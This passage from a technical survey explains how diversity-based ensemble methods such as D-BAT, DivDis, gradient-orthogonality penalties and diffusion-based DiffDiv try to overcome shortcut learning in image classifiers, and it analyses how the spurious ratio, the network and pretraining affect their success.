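Earlier methods needed no disagreement set, because they made classifiers respond to different changes in the training inputs themselves. A classifier's input gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, lists how much its output would change for a small change in each number of the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, train classifiers whose gradients are perpendicular. If someone changes an input by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output of $g$ fastest, the output of $f$ changes by

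$$f(x + \epsilon \nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x),$$

which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. The penalty is the average squared cosine of the angle between them at the training points. It is largest when the gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Ross and colleagues tested this mainly on tables of measurements. In one test, they trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average and tested on the outlying half. On the ionosphere dataset, their method scored an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary ensemble, while on sonar both scored 0.81. In predicting deaths in hospital, the method raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples but gave no improvement with the full dataset of about a million patient visits. They suggest that a wider range of classifiers can fit small or selective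 datasets, which is consistent with underspecification.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar penalty to shortcut cues in images. On the four-picture collages, 32 networks trained without the penalty all relied on the handwritten digit. Among 96 networks trained with it, the best network for each of the other cues reached 84.7% accuracy on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on CIFAR objects. The CIFAR result was still seven points below its upper bound. On photographs of activities such as climbing, tested in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 networks improved only from 64.9% to 67.1%. As with DivDis, choosing the best network requires outside information.

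The collages suit this method because each cue has its own block of pixels, so networks with perpendicular gradients can specialise in different blocks. Scimeca and colleagues note that such methods may be at a disadvantage when different cues share the same area. Suppose a heart covers 100 pixels, and one classifier averages the greenness of the left 50 while another averages the greenness of the right 50. Their gradients share no pixels, so the penalty is zero, but the two always make the same prediction on evenly coloured hearts. D-BAT would penalise this pair because it compares their predictions on a red heart, not the pixels they use.

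Shared pixels can also make the penalty high for two classifiers that use different cues. If an input is two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the cues are $u$ and $u + v$, the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The squared cosine of the angle between them is one half, so training pushes the classifiers away from the pair of rules a researcher would want.

Ross and colleagues recognise that classifiers with perpendicular gradients can still behave alike. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and two boundaries that are perpendicular in the full space can give equivalent answers on that part. They propose comparing gradients only along the directions in which real data vary. The user has to estimate these directions first.

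Gradient methods also do poorly with only two classifiers. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the penalty from Teney and colleagues on images with a zero or one above a seven or nine. The two heads either lost accuracy or made little use of the harder lower digit. On the completely correlated Waterbirds data, Lee and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 33.4% for the same method with two heads, close to an ordinary ensemble's 34.8%. Overlapping pixels cannot be the main reason, since the cues in both datasets occupy mostly separate areas. But Teney and colleagues used between 8 and 96 networks on their collages, so two heads are not a full test of their method.

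### Tests on images

Pagliardini and colleagues built three datasets in which the shortcut and the label are completely correlated. The first contains handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit. The second places a handwritten zero or one above a picture of a coat or a dress, and the third does the same with a car or a truck. In the test images, the colour or the upper digit is random. They also used three existing benchmarks. For Waterbirds, they kept the original training set, in which the correlation is incomplete. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, and they trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. Camelyon17 is the tumour dataset from several hospitals.

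They ran most tasks in two ways, taking the unlabelled images either from the same source as the test images or from elsewhere. For the stacked pictures, the images from elsewhere had other items of clothing in place of coats and dresses, and frogs, cats and other objects in place of cars and trucks. For the coloured digits, they trained and tested on 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 in random colours as the disagreement set. The table gives test accuracy for a single network.

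| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | Ordinary training, second setup | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
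| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Ordinary training did little better than guessing on the three artificial tasks, where chance is 10% for ten digits, 20% for five and 50% for the stacked pictures. D-BAT reached 90% on coloured digits, even though colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Its accuracy was almost the same when the disagreement set contained none of the digits in the task, so a user may not need unlabelled images of the exact classes. The vehicles were harder, and most of the improvement disappeared when the disagreement set contained no cars or trucks.

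These accuracies are for the better of two networks. Pagliardini and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on labelled validation images. In the artificial tasks, those images also had random colours or upper digits, so the choice relied on labelled cue-conflict examples, although the training did not.

The gains on the existing benchmarks vary widely. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points, which is not comparable with the worst-group figures for DivDis. On Office-Home, accuracy barely changed for a single network, and averaging the predictions of two D-BAT networks gave only 0.6 or 0.7 points more than averaging those of two ordinary ones. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose by 12.8 points with unlabelled images from the test hospital and by 8.5 with images from a different hospital, though again it is not clear which cue the network used.

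### Recognising the disagreement set

The proof for D-BAT assumed that an input contains only colour and shape, but real images contain much more. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if telling the disagreement set from the training set is easier than learning a new cue. Suppose someone drew all the unlabelled hearts and squares on slightly greyer paper. The second classifier could then learn this rule:

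$$h_2(x) = \begin{cases} h_1(x) & \text{on white paper,} \\ \text{the opposite of } h_1(x) & \text{on grey paper.} \end{cases}$$

This rule fits every training label and contradicts the colour classifier on every unlabelled drawing, so both parts of the loss are as low as they can be. But it still depends on colour and does not use shape. Given a red heart on white paper, it would give the same wrong answer as the first classifier. Simplicity bias makes this outcome more likely, because paper brightness is an easier cue than shape. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as looking for the best rule among the few simplest ones, and a bad disagreement set adds a new shortcut to that group.

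The tests on stacked pictures give some idea of how often this happened. When the unlabelled images resembled the test images, a network that merely reversed the digit classifier's answers would have scored about 50%, because the upper digit was random. The 94.8% on clothing therefore shows that the network used the clothing. When the disagreement set contained frogs and cats instead of vehicles, a network could recognise the unfamiliar objects, reverse its answers for them, and still follow the digit whenever it saw a car or truck. That would also give 50% on the test images, and the measured accuracy was 58.0%. This result is consistent with the network behaving that way but does not prove it, because pictures of frogs and cats may also be less useful for learning to distinguish cars from trucks.

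The weight $\alpha$ offers only limited protection. In the experiments, it ranged from 1 down to one millionth, which was the best value for Camelyon17. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for this range. Large networks need a smaller weight because they overfit the disagreement set more easily and can disagree without using new cues. A smaller weight also works better when the unlabelled images resemble the training images, because the first classifier is then right about many of them and a large weight would force the second to make mistakes. But reducing $\alpha$ also weakens the pressure to learn a new cue. Pagliardini and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for the existing benchmarks by comparing accuracy on labelled validation images, which is another use of extra labels.

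Creating a disagreement set from the training data can produce an extreme form of the same problem. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this with points in a plane. They moved each training point slightly in the direction that made the two classifiers disagree most, and D-BAT then found a second rule. They report that this doesn't work for deep networks on images. Such networks are so sensitive to tiny changes in pixels that some small change nearly always makes them disagree, whatever cues they use.

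### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement can also be used to detect inputs unlike the training data. If two classifiers give class 1 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, each is confident, but their average is 0.5. The entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.69 nats, the highest possible value for two classes. If both had given 0.95, the entropy would have been 0.20 nats.

Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using the other eight digits as the disagreement set. They blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, and extended the blend past either end to produce images unlike both. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about images far from the boundary, although the amount of uncertainty varied considerably between runs. Both kinds of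 pair classified normal digits with about 99% accuracy.

A larger test used ensembles of four networks, trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the other five as the disagreement set. On images from another dataset, CIFAR-100, ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly gave theirs a probability below 0.7. Accuracy on the five training classes was slightly lower with D-BAT, at 91.2% compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

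These results are not evidence that the networks learned different cues, because a network that recognises unfamiliar images and reverses its answers for them would do well on both tests. In shortcut learning, this would be a way to satisfy the disagreement objective without learning a different cue, but here it is close to the desired behaviour. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) had already pursued this behaviour by training classifiers to disagree on new kinds of input and agree on familiar ones, using unlabelled data that contain both.

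A disagreement set for this purpose doesn't need to contain new combinations of cues. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes one by blurring each training image with a probability of 30%. Several heads learn the correct labels from the clear images and learn to disagree on the blurred ones. A blurred green heart is still green and heart-shaped, so both cues still indicate the same label, and disagreement on the image cannot separate them.

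## When disagreement finds the intended cue

DivDis trains classifiers to make independent predictions on the unlabelled images, while D-BAT trains them to contradict each other, so the same images are unlikely to suit both methods. Benoit and colleagues (ICLR 2024) compared the two methods using the code published with each, varying the unlabelled images, the network and the number of classifiers.

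### The spurious ratio

Benoit and colleagues describe a set of unlabelled images by its spurious ratio, the share of the set on which the shortcut cue gives the same answer as the true label. If $s$ is a classifier that follows the shortcut and $h^*$ gives the true labels, the spurious ratio of a dataset $D$ is

$$r_D = P_{x \sim D}\big(s(x) = h^*(x)\big).$$

Suppose a set of ten unlabelled drawings contains two green hearts, two red squares, three red hearts and three green squares. Colour gives the right class for the green hearts and red squares, four of the ten drawings, so the ratio is 0.4. Without those four drawings, it would be 0. The original training set contains only green hearts and red squares, so its ratio is 1.

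The ratio determines how heavily each method penalises the pair of classifiers a researcher wants, one using colour and one using shape. In the table, each classifier gives its answer a probability of 99%, the two shapes are equally common, and so are the two colours.

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT: agreement loss | DivDis: mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0 |
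| 0.75 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3.92 | 0.60 |

D-BAT penalises this pair least when colour is always wrong, while DivDis penalises it least when colour is right half the time. At other ratios, another pair may have a lower loss, and training then moves towards that pair.

Daniels and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The correct pair reaches the lowest possible D-BAT loss only at a ratio of 0, and the lowest possible mutual information only when the two cues are statistically independent. Independence corresponds to a ratio of 0.5 only if the classes are balanced. If a share $p$ of the drawings are hearts and a share $q$ are green, the cues can be independent only at a ratio of

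$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With 20% hearts and 20% green drawings, this is $0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68$. The best ratio for DivDis therefore depends on how common each class is among the unlabelled images.

### Two boundaries in a square

Benoit and colleagues illustrate the effect of each loss using the points in a square from the DivDis experiments. Horizontal position is the intended cue, and vertical position is the shortcut.

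| Quarter of the square | Labelled? | True class | Class by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right | No | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | No | 0 | 1 |

The classifiers can use only straight boundaries through the centre. The first is assumed to have learned the shortcut, the horizontal boundary, and the correct second classifier has a vertical boundary. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so Benoit and colleagues added DivDis-Seq, which keeps the DivDis loss but trains one classifier after another, as D-BAT does. Any difference between DivDis-Seq and D-BAT then comes from the loss.

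At a ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points lie in the upper right and lower left, and D-BAT's second classifier has to contradict the first on all of them. The vertical boundary does this, as do the horizontal one with its classes swapped and every boundary between them that runs through the upper left and lower right. Only the vertical boundary also gets every labelled point right, so D-BAT finds it. DivDis-Seq requires its second classifier to agree with the first on half of the unlabelled points, so it finds a diagonal that cuts the upper right and lower left quarters in two. This diagonal fits every label but misclassifies a quarter of the whole square, which is no better than the diagonal that Lee and colleagues got from ordinary training.

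At a ratio of 0.5, the unlabelled points fill the whole square and the outcomes are reversed. The vertical boundary agrees with the horizontal one on exactly half of the points, so DivDis-Seq finds it. D-BAT now also rewards disagreement in the upper left and lower right, where the first classifier is correct. Only the horizontal boundary with swapped classes disagrees with the first classifier everywhere, so D-BAT finds that boundary, even though it misclassifies every labelled point.

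D-BAT's loss effectively trains the second classifier to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image, and DivDis's loss trains it to disagree on half of them when the classes are balanced. But how often the intended cue disagrees with the shortcut depends on the images. If that frequency doesn't match the loss's target, the second classifier can reach the target only by making mistakes.

For DivDis-Seq, Benoit and colleagues derive the size of the error between these two cases. The angle between the second boundary and the horizontal is

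$$\beta(r) = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r}.$$

At a ratio of 0.25, the unlabelled points cover the upper right quarter and an adjoining strip of the upper left that is one third as wide as the quarter. If each quarter has area 1, the unlabelled part of the upper half has area 4/3, and the classifiers must agree on half of it, or 2/3. The labels already make them agree on the strip, which has area 1/3, so they must also agree on an area of 1/3 in the upper right, where the first classifier is wrong. The lower half works the same way. The resulting boundary is at about 56 degrees and misclassifies a sixth of the square.

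The proof for D-BAT is less secure. It assumes that both classifiers are completely certain, which makes the disagreement loss infinite for any unlabelled point on which they agree. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the second classifier will ignore the labels no matter how small the weight $\alpha$ on disagreement is. But the cross-entropy loss is also infinite for any labelled point that a classifier gets wrong with complete certainty. With real classifiers, the outcome must depend on $\alpha$, and Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ has to be large enough.

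In the paper's experiments, with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually away from the correct one as the ratio rose. When a small three-layer network replaced the straight boundaries, D-BAT found the true boundary only at a ratio of 0 and misclassified labelled points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq fitted the labels at every ratio tested. The paper gives no proof for the usual version of DivDis, in which the heads learn together, but in the experiments this version found both boundaries at a ratio of 0.5 and missed the true one at 0.

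### Tests on joined pictures and faces

Benoit and colleagues then tested the prediction on the stacked digits and vehicles. They set the ratio of the unlabelled images by choosing how many kept or reversed the pairing from the labelled images. The test images had a ratio of 0.5 and were labelled by vehicle.

D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0, and both versions of DivDis were most accurate at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. All the methods got worse as the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1, where they were close to chance. This is unavoidable, because at a ratio of 1 the cues never conflict in the unlabelled images. The pattern was the same for images that joined digits to coats and dresses.

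Neither tuning $\alpha$ nor training more classifiers made up for an unsuitable ratio. When Benoit and colleagues chose the best of several $\alpha$ values separately for each ratio, D-BAT was still best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5.

Still, a method can do well away from its best ratio. Pagliardini and colleagues reported that D-BAT reached 94.8% accuracy on digits above clothing, using unlabelled images with random digits (a ratio of about 0.5). The two studies used different training settings, so a user cannot predict from the ratio alone how much accuracy a method will lose.

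The effect was also much smaller on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise hair colour, which was completely correlated with gender, the shortcut cue. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method was most accurate at the predicted ratio, but by only 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis-Seq. D-BAT had no advantage even at a ratio of 0. Accuracy fell by far the most at a ratio of 1, so having some conflicting images mattered more here than having the ideal number.

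Class imbalance may explain part of this. In the version of this dataset that Daniels and colleagues used, 98% of the images on which hair colour and gender conflict show dark-haired women, because blond men are rare. If nearly everyone in a set has dark hair, gender reveals little about hair colour, so the two cues are close to independent even at a ratio of 0, which suits DivDis. Benoit and colleagues' unlabelled images may have had a similar imbalance.

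Daniels and colleagues also tested both methods at five ratios from 0 to 0.9, on six datasets that included text as well as images. They measured how well the two classifiers together recovered both cues, compared with ordinary training. Averaged over the datasets, D-BAT again did best at 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Because these experiments used different networks and a different way of choosing settings, they are good evidence that the pattern is not specific to one group's code.

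They also found that D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every ratio, which they attribute to datasets where neither cue is much simpler than the other. On such data, ordinary training tends to combine the cues, as the diagonal boundary did in the square, and a second classifier trained to disagree with that mixture does not isolate either cue. They saw a sign of this on the original Waterbirds data. D-BAT's accuracy in recognising birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6% when one of its two classifiers was trained on background labels instead of bird labels, but the method was meant to work without such group labels.

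### Why disagreement alone is not enough

Even with an ideal ratio, a second classifier can satisfy the loss without using the intended cue. Benoit and colleagues prove this for tasks with two classes. For $N$ unlabelled images, there can be $2N - 1$ classifiers that all fit the training labels. Any two of them agree on at most half of the unlabelled images, and none is right on more than half.

Four images are enough to see how. Suppose that all four belong to class 1, so the correct answers are 1111. Seven other patterns of answers are

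0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110.

Any two of these agree on at most two images, and none gets more than two right. A flexible enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training labels. An ensemble of seven classifiers could therefore be as varied as the method requires and still do no better than guessing.

The theorem shows that such ensembles exist, but it does not show that training finds them. The classifiers that training finds depend on which rules the network readily learns, so Benoit and colleagues measured whether the second classifiers followed such rules. They labeled a set of images with a classifier, trained two new networks on those labeled images from different starting points, and checked how often the new networks agreed on other images. High agreement means that the original classifier follows a rule that this kind of network readily learns.

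The test used CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten classes divided into two groups of five and an artificial shortcut added. New networks agreed on 83% of images when trained on the true labels and on 63% when the labels outside the training set were random. For classifiers found by D-BAT and DivDis, agreement was 82% and 81%. These classifiers had learned consistent rules, but their accuracy on the true task was 60.1% and 57.3%, where chance is 50%. The networks' inductive biases therefore kept these classifiers from being arbitrary but did not lead them to the intended cue.

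### The choice of network and pretraining

A network's biases affect which rule it learns, so changing the network should change the result. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. Eight had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals. Some of these had learned from the labels, and others from tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image (MAE).

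The table shows seven of the combinations on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
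| Vision transformer, DINO (no labels) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| Vision transformer, MAE (no labels) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

These are upper bounds on the accuracy a user would get, because the study assumes an oracle that always picks the best of the trained classifiers. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for a user who makes this choice with a few extra labels or by inspecting what each head responds to. A wrong choice can greatly lower accuracy. D-BAT's first network is an ordinary one, so with a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, picking it instead of the second would reduce worst-group accuracy from 67.7% to 30.1%.

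Even with the oracle, the best choice of network beat the second best by about 10 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. The exact ranking is uncertain, since the three runs of DivDis with MoCo-v2 had a standard deviation of 10 points, but the differences across the whole table are far larger. Without pretraining, neither method classified more than a quarter of its worst group correctly.

Pretraining is therefore another source of outside information. ImageNet's classes include many species of bird, so a network trained on its labels has learned to tell some birds apart before training on Waterbirds. The disagreement loss then only has to make one classifier use what the network can already detect. A user with unusual images, such as scans from a new instrument, may not have a pretrained network that helps in this way.

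The vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels performed best on Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects in several visual styles. Its accuracy was 75.9% with ordinary training, 79.2% with D-BAT and 70.7% with DivDis. A ResNet50 pretrained on the same labels reached 58.3% with ordinary training. Switching from the ResNet50 to the transformer improved accuracy by over 17 points, and adding D-BAT improved it by about three more. On Waterbirds, disagreement accounted for much more of the improvement, but only with a suitable network.

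ImageNet accuracy doesn't show which network to choose either. The transformer pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy after further training, but it was not the best choice for either method on either dataset.

### When the best network depends on the unlabelled images

The choices of network and unlabelled images also interact. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT by building a dataset with two shortcuts. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, with aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one group and the remaining classes in the other. They then took two artificial labellings of the same images, one that a plain feed-forward network learns more easily and one that suits a ResNet18, a small convolutional network.

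Training used about 12,000 images on which both artificial labellings matched the true one, so each network was expected to learn its own preferred shortcut first. The experimenters kept these images fixed and assembled two sets of unlabelled images. In each set, one network's shortcut was always wrong and the other's was right half the time. The table gives D-BAT's test accuracy.

| Unlabelled images | Feed-forward network | ResNet18 |
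|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network's shortcut always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Each network did well when its own shortcut had a ratio of 0 and fell close to chance when that ratio was 0.5. As the experimenters gradually changed one set into the other, accuracy rose roughly linearly for one network and fell roughly linearly for the other. A vision transformer and a ResNet18 showed a similar but weaker effect. The transformer scored 76.4% on the set that suited it and 68.1% on the other.

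Benoit and colleagues compare this construction to an adversarial attack because they chose the images with full knowledge of each network's preferences. The experiment shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs. They expect DivDis to behave similarly but did not test it. The experiment also establishes that a dataset has no single spurious ratio. The same unlabelled images have a ratio of 0 for one shortcut and 0.5 for another, and which ratio matters depends on what the first classifier has learned.

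### Training more than two classifiers

If two classifiers miss the intended cue, a third or fourth might find it. Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra classifiers could close the gap between the second-best network for each method and the best one.

On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second network had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%. The third, fourth and fifth reached only about 45%, so adding them did not improve the best result. DivDis reached 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, differences well within the variation between runs. On Office-Home, extra networks improved D-BAT by less than a percentage point, while DivDis dropped from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five.

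Much larger ensembles made DivDis worse. Its loss averages over all pairs of heads, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs, so two heads that use the same cue have very little effect on the average. A preliminary investigation suggested that with more than about eight heads, training no longer reduces the disagreement loss properly. Benoit and colleagues propose penalising the most similar pair instead of the average. They did not test D-BAT with ensembles this large because training so many networks in sequence would take too long.

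These results differ from those on the four-picture collages, where four DivDis heads recovered every cue better than two did. Each collage contains four cues, while Waterbirds has one main shortcut and one intended cue, so two heads are enough for Waterbirds in principle. More heads can help when a dataset has more cues than heads, but they do not help a network that has trouble learning the intended cue.

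### Using the methods when the ratio is unknown

A researcher who builds a benchmark can set the ratio, but a user with a folder of unlabelled images usually doesn't know it and can't learn it by counting how often the classifiers disagree. In the square, DivDis-Seq's two classifiers disagreed on half of the unlabelled points at every ratio from 0 to 0.5, because the loss rewards that. The disagreement rate therefore would not have distinguished the correct boundary from the diagonal.

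Labelling a random sample of the unlabelled images would let the user estimate the ratio. If the first classifier follows the shortcut, the ratio is that classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled images. If the user labels 100 images and the classifier is right on 40, the ratio is probably between 0.3 and 0.5, which favours DivDis if the classes are balanced. But the sample also contains about 60 labelled cue-conflict examples. The user could train on them directly and no longer needs disagreement to show that the shortcut fails.

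Without such labels, D-BAT still gives some warning when the ratio is too high, because contradicting a correct first classifier can force the second to get labelled images wrong. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT's loss on held-out labelled images was strongly correlated with its accuracy on the target images. They found no such correlation for DivDis. A D-BAT user could therefore reduce the disagreement weight until the second classifier fits the labels again, but this wouldn't show that it has learned the intended cue.

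The ratio is probably often high. If someone photographs birds where they normally live, the background may indicate the right answer for 90% of the images. At a ratio of 0.9, both methods are far from their best conditions. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or deliberately collecting images with a suitable ratio. They test neither idea, and both require information about the shortcut.

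Daniels and colleagues try to estimate the share of conflicting images without target labels. Their method, ACE, trains classifiers to disagree on only part of the unlabelled set, and the user increases that part until the loss on held-out images gets noticeably worse. The change in loss was a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But they chose the cut-off for "noticeably worse" after seeing the true shares and the test accuracy, and they have not shown that the same cut-off works on other datasets.

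## What diffusion models generate when trained on fully correlated features

Scimeca and colleagues designed DiffDiv for users who cannot collect unlabelled images with conflicting cues. The method can work only if a diffusion model trained on just green hearts and red squares sometimes generates a red heart.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. At each training step, the program takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the image with noise:

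$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values and $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Scimeca and colleagues use $\alpha_t = \cos(\pi t/2)$. The squares of $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ usually add up to 1, which gives $\sigma_t = \sin(\pi t/2)$. At $t = 0$ the image is intact, at $t = 0.5$ image and noise each have a weight of 0.71, and at $t = 1$ only noise remains.

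A neural network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean image. Training lowers the loss

$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right) \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2,$$

which is the squared error of the estimate times a factor that grows as the noise shrinks. The factor is 2 at $t = 0.5$ and about 41 at $t = 0.1$, where most of the detail is already visible and the network has little excuse for getting it wrong. Many other diffusion models predict the noise $\varepsilon$ instead of the image. Since $z_t$ is known, either estimate determines the other.

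To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in small steps. To get from level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it computes

$$z_s = \alpha_s \hat{x} + \sigma_s \, \frac{z_t - \alpha_t \hat{x}}{\sigma_t}.$$

The fraction is the network's implied estimate of the noise, so each step mixes the current guess at the clean image with slightly less of that noise than the step before. Scimeca and colleagues use 250 steps.

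The estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is an average of all the clean images that could have produced $z_t$, weighted by how probable each one is. When the noise is heavy, this average is a blur of many training images. As the noise falls, fewer images remain plausible, and the estimate sharpens.

### Why a red heart is an error

A small calculation shows what a perfect model would do with the hearts and squares. Reduce each drawing to two numbers, one for colour (+1 for green, −1 for red) and one for shape (+1 for a heart, −1 for a square). The training set then contains only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If $z_1$ is the noisy colour and $z_2$ the noisy shape, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is

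$$\hat{x}_1 = \hat{x}_2 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(z_1 + z_2)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The estimates for colour and shape are always equal, because in the training data each one reveals the other. Sampling with this formula ends at a green heart or a red square, depending on the starting noise, and never at a red heart.

Now suppose the network estimates colour only from the noisy colour and shape only from the noisy shape, as $\tanh(\alpha z_1/\sigma^2)$ and $\tanh(\alpha z_2/\sigma^2)$. Take a noisy colour of 0.9 and a noisy shape of −0.5 at $t = 0.5$. The best estimate is 0.51 for both, which leans towards a green heart, whereas the separate estimates are 0.85 and −0.61, which lean towards a green square. Sampling this way produces all four combinations equally often, so half the drawings are cue-conflict examples.

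This second network has a higher training loss because it doesn't use some of the information in the training data. New combinations of colour and shape are therefore useful fitting errors, and training that lowers the loss far enough will remove them. A network that fits badly may also make other errors, such as drawing brown smears or shapes with half a lobe missing. DiffDiv needs a model that makes errors in how it combines colour and shape but few others.

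### Three phases of training

Scimeca and colleagues measured how often this happens on ColorDSprites, a collection of simple drawings like those in the card-sorting experiments. Four cues (colour, orientation, scale and shape) with three classes each give $3^4 = 81$ combinations. They trained the diffusion model, a network with about 9 million parameters, on 34,998 drawings from the diagonal set, which contains only three of these combinations.

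They trained the diffusion model for up to 1,200 epochs (passes through the training images), generated images at different points in training, and kept all of them. To classify these images, they trained another network on the full dataset, which contains all 81 combinations. This classifier was almost perfect on real drawings. It assigned each generated image to one of the three combinations the diffusion model was trained on or to one of the 78 others.

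The share of new combinations fell during training, and the study divides the curve into three phases. During the burn-in, the judge labels a large share of the images as new combinations, but they do not yet look like the data. In the "originative" phase that follows, new combinations are less frequent and the drawings are closer to real ones. In the exact phase, the model reproduces the training distribution almost perfectly and the new combinations largely disappear. The calculation above predicts this order.

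Scimeca and colleagues place the originative phase at roughly 10 to 100 epochs. Their sample drawings from a model trained for 25 epochs include both green and white hearts, though the training hearts had a single colour class. They had no judge for two collections of face photographs, so they located the phase by how much the images made an ensemble's predictions vary. It came at about 450 to 800 epochs for UTKFace (1,634 training images) and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA (2,914).

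An epoch is much shorter on a small dataset, so these figures exaggerate the differences. Measured in images processed, the ranges are 0.35 to 3.5 million for the drawings, 0.7 to 1.3 million for UTKFace and 2.9 to 3.5 million for CelebA. Even so, a user could not apply one dataset's stopping point to another.

The first version of this work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), concluded that diffusion models have an inherent ability to represent cues independently even when the cues are completely correlated. Its evidence was a selection of generated images with new combinations of cues, such as a female child when age and gender always matched in the training data. The later measurement supports a narrower claim. A network might still encode colour and shape separately in the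 exact phase, but the images it generates follow the correlation, and an ensemble receives only the images.

### What the judge counts as new

The judge has to choose a class for every cue, even for an image with no recognisable object. Of its 81 possible answers, 78 count as new combinations, so if it answered at random on malformed images, it would count 96% of them as new. The high share during the burn-in would be expected from noise alone and is not evidence of recombination.

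The same effect could inflate the figure in the originative phase. If a share $m$ of the images is malformed and a share $g$ of the well-formed ones shows a new combination, the judge reports about

$$(1 - m)\,g + 0.96\,m.$$

A hypothetical reported share of 30% could mean that every image is well formed and 30% are new, or that 31% are malformed and the rest all repeat combinations from training. Some of the sample drawings are clearly hearts in new colours, so the model does generate some new combinations, but the samples do not show how often.

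If a drawing's size lies between two training sizes, the judge may also put it in the wrong scale class, so that it counts as new although it is closer to a blend than a recombination. Even a judge that was right 99% of the time on each cue would misread at least one of the four cues on about 4% of images.

Even a correct count would not show which correlation the model had broken. Of the 78 new combinations, 24 still pair each colour with its usual shape and differ only in scale or orientation, so a shape classifier and a colour classifier would agree on them. Reporting the rate for each pair of cues would help, as would letting the judge reject images. Because ColorDSprites contains real drawings of every combination, one could also measure how far each generated image is from the nearest real drawing of the combination the judge assigns to it.

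### Models that receive a request

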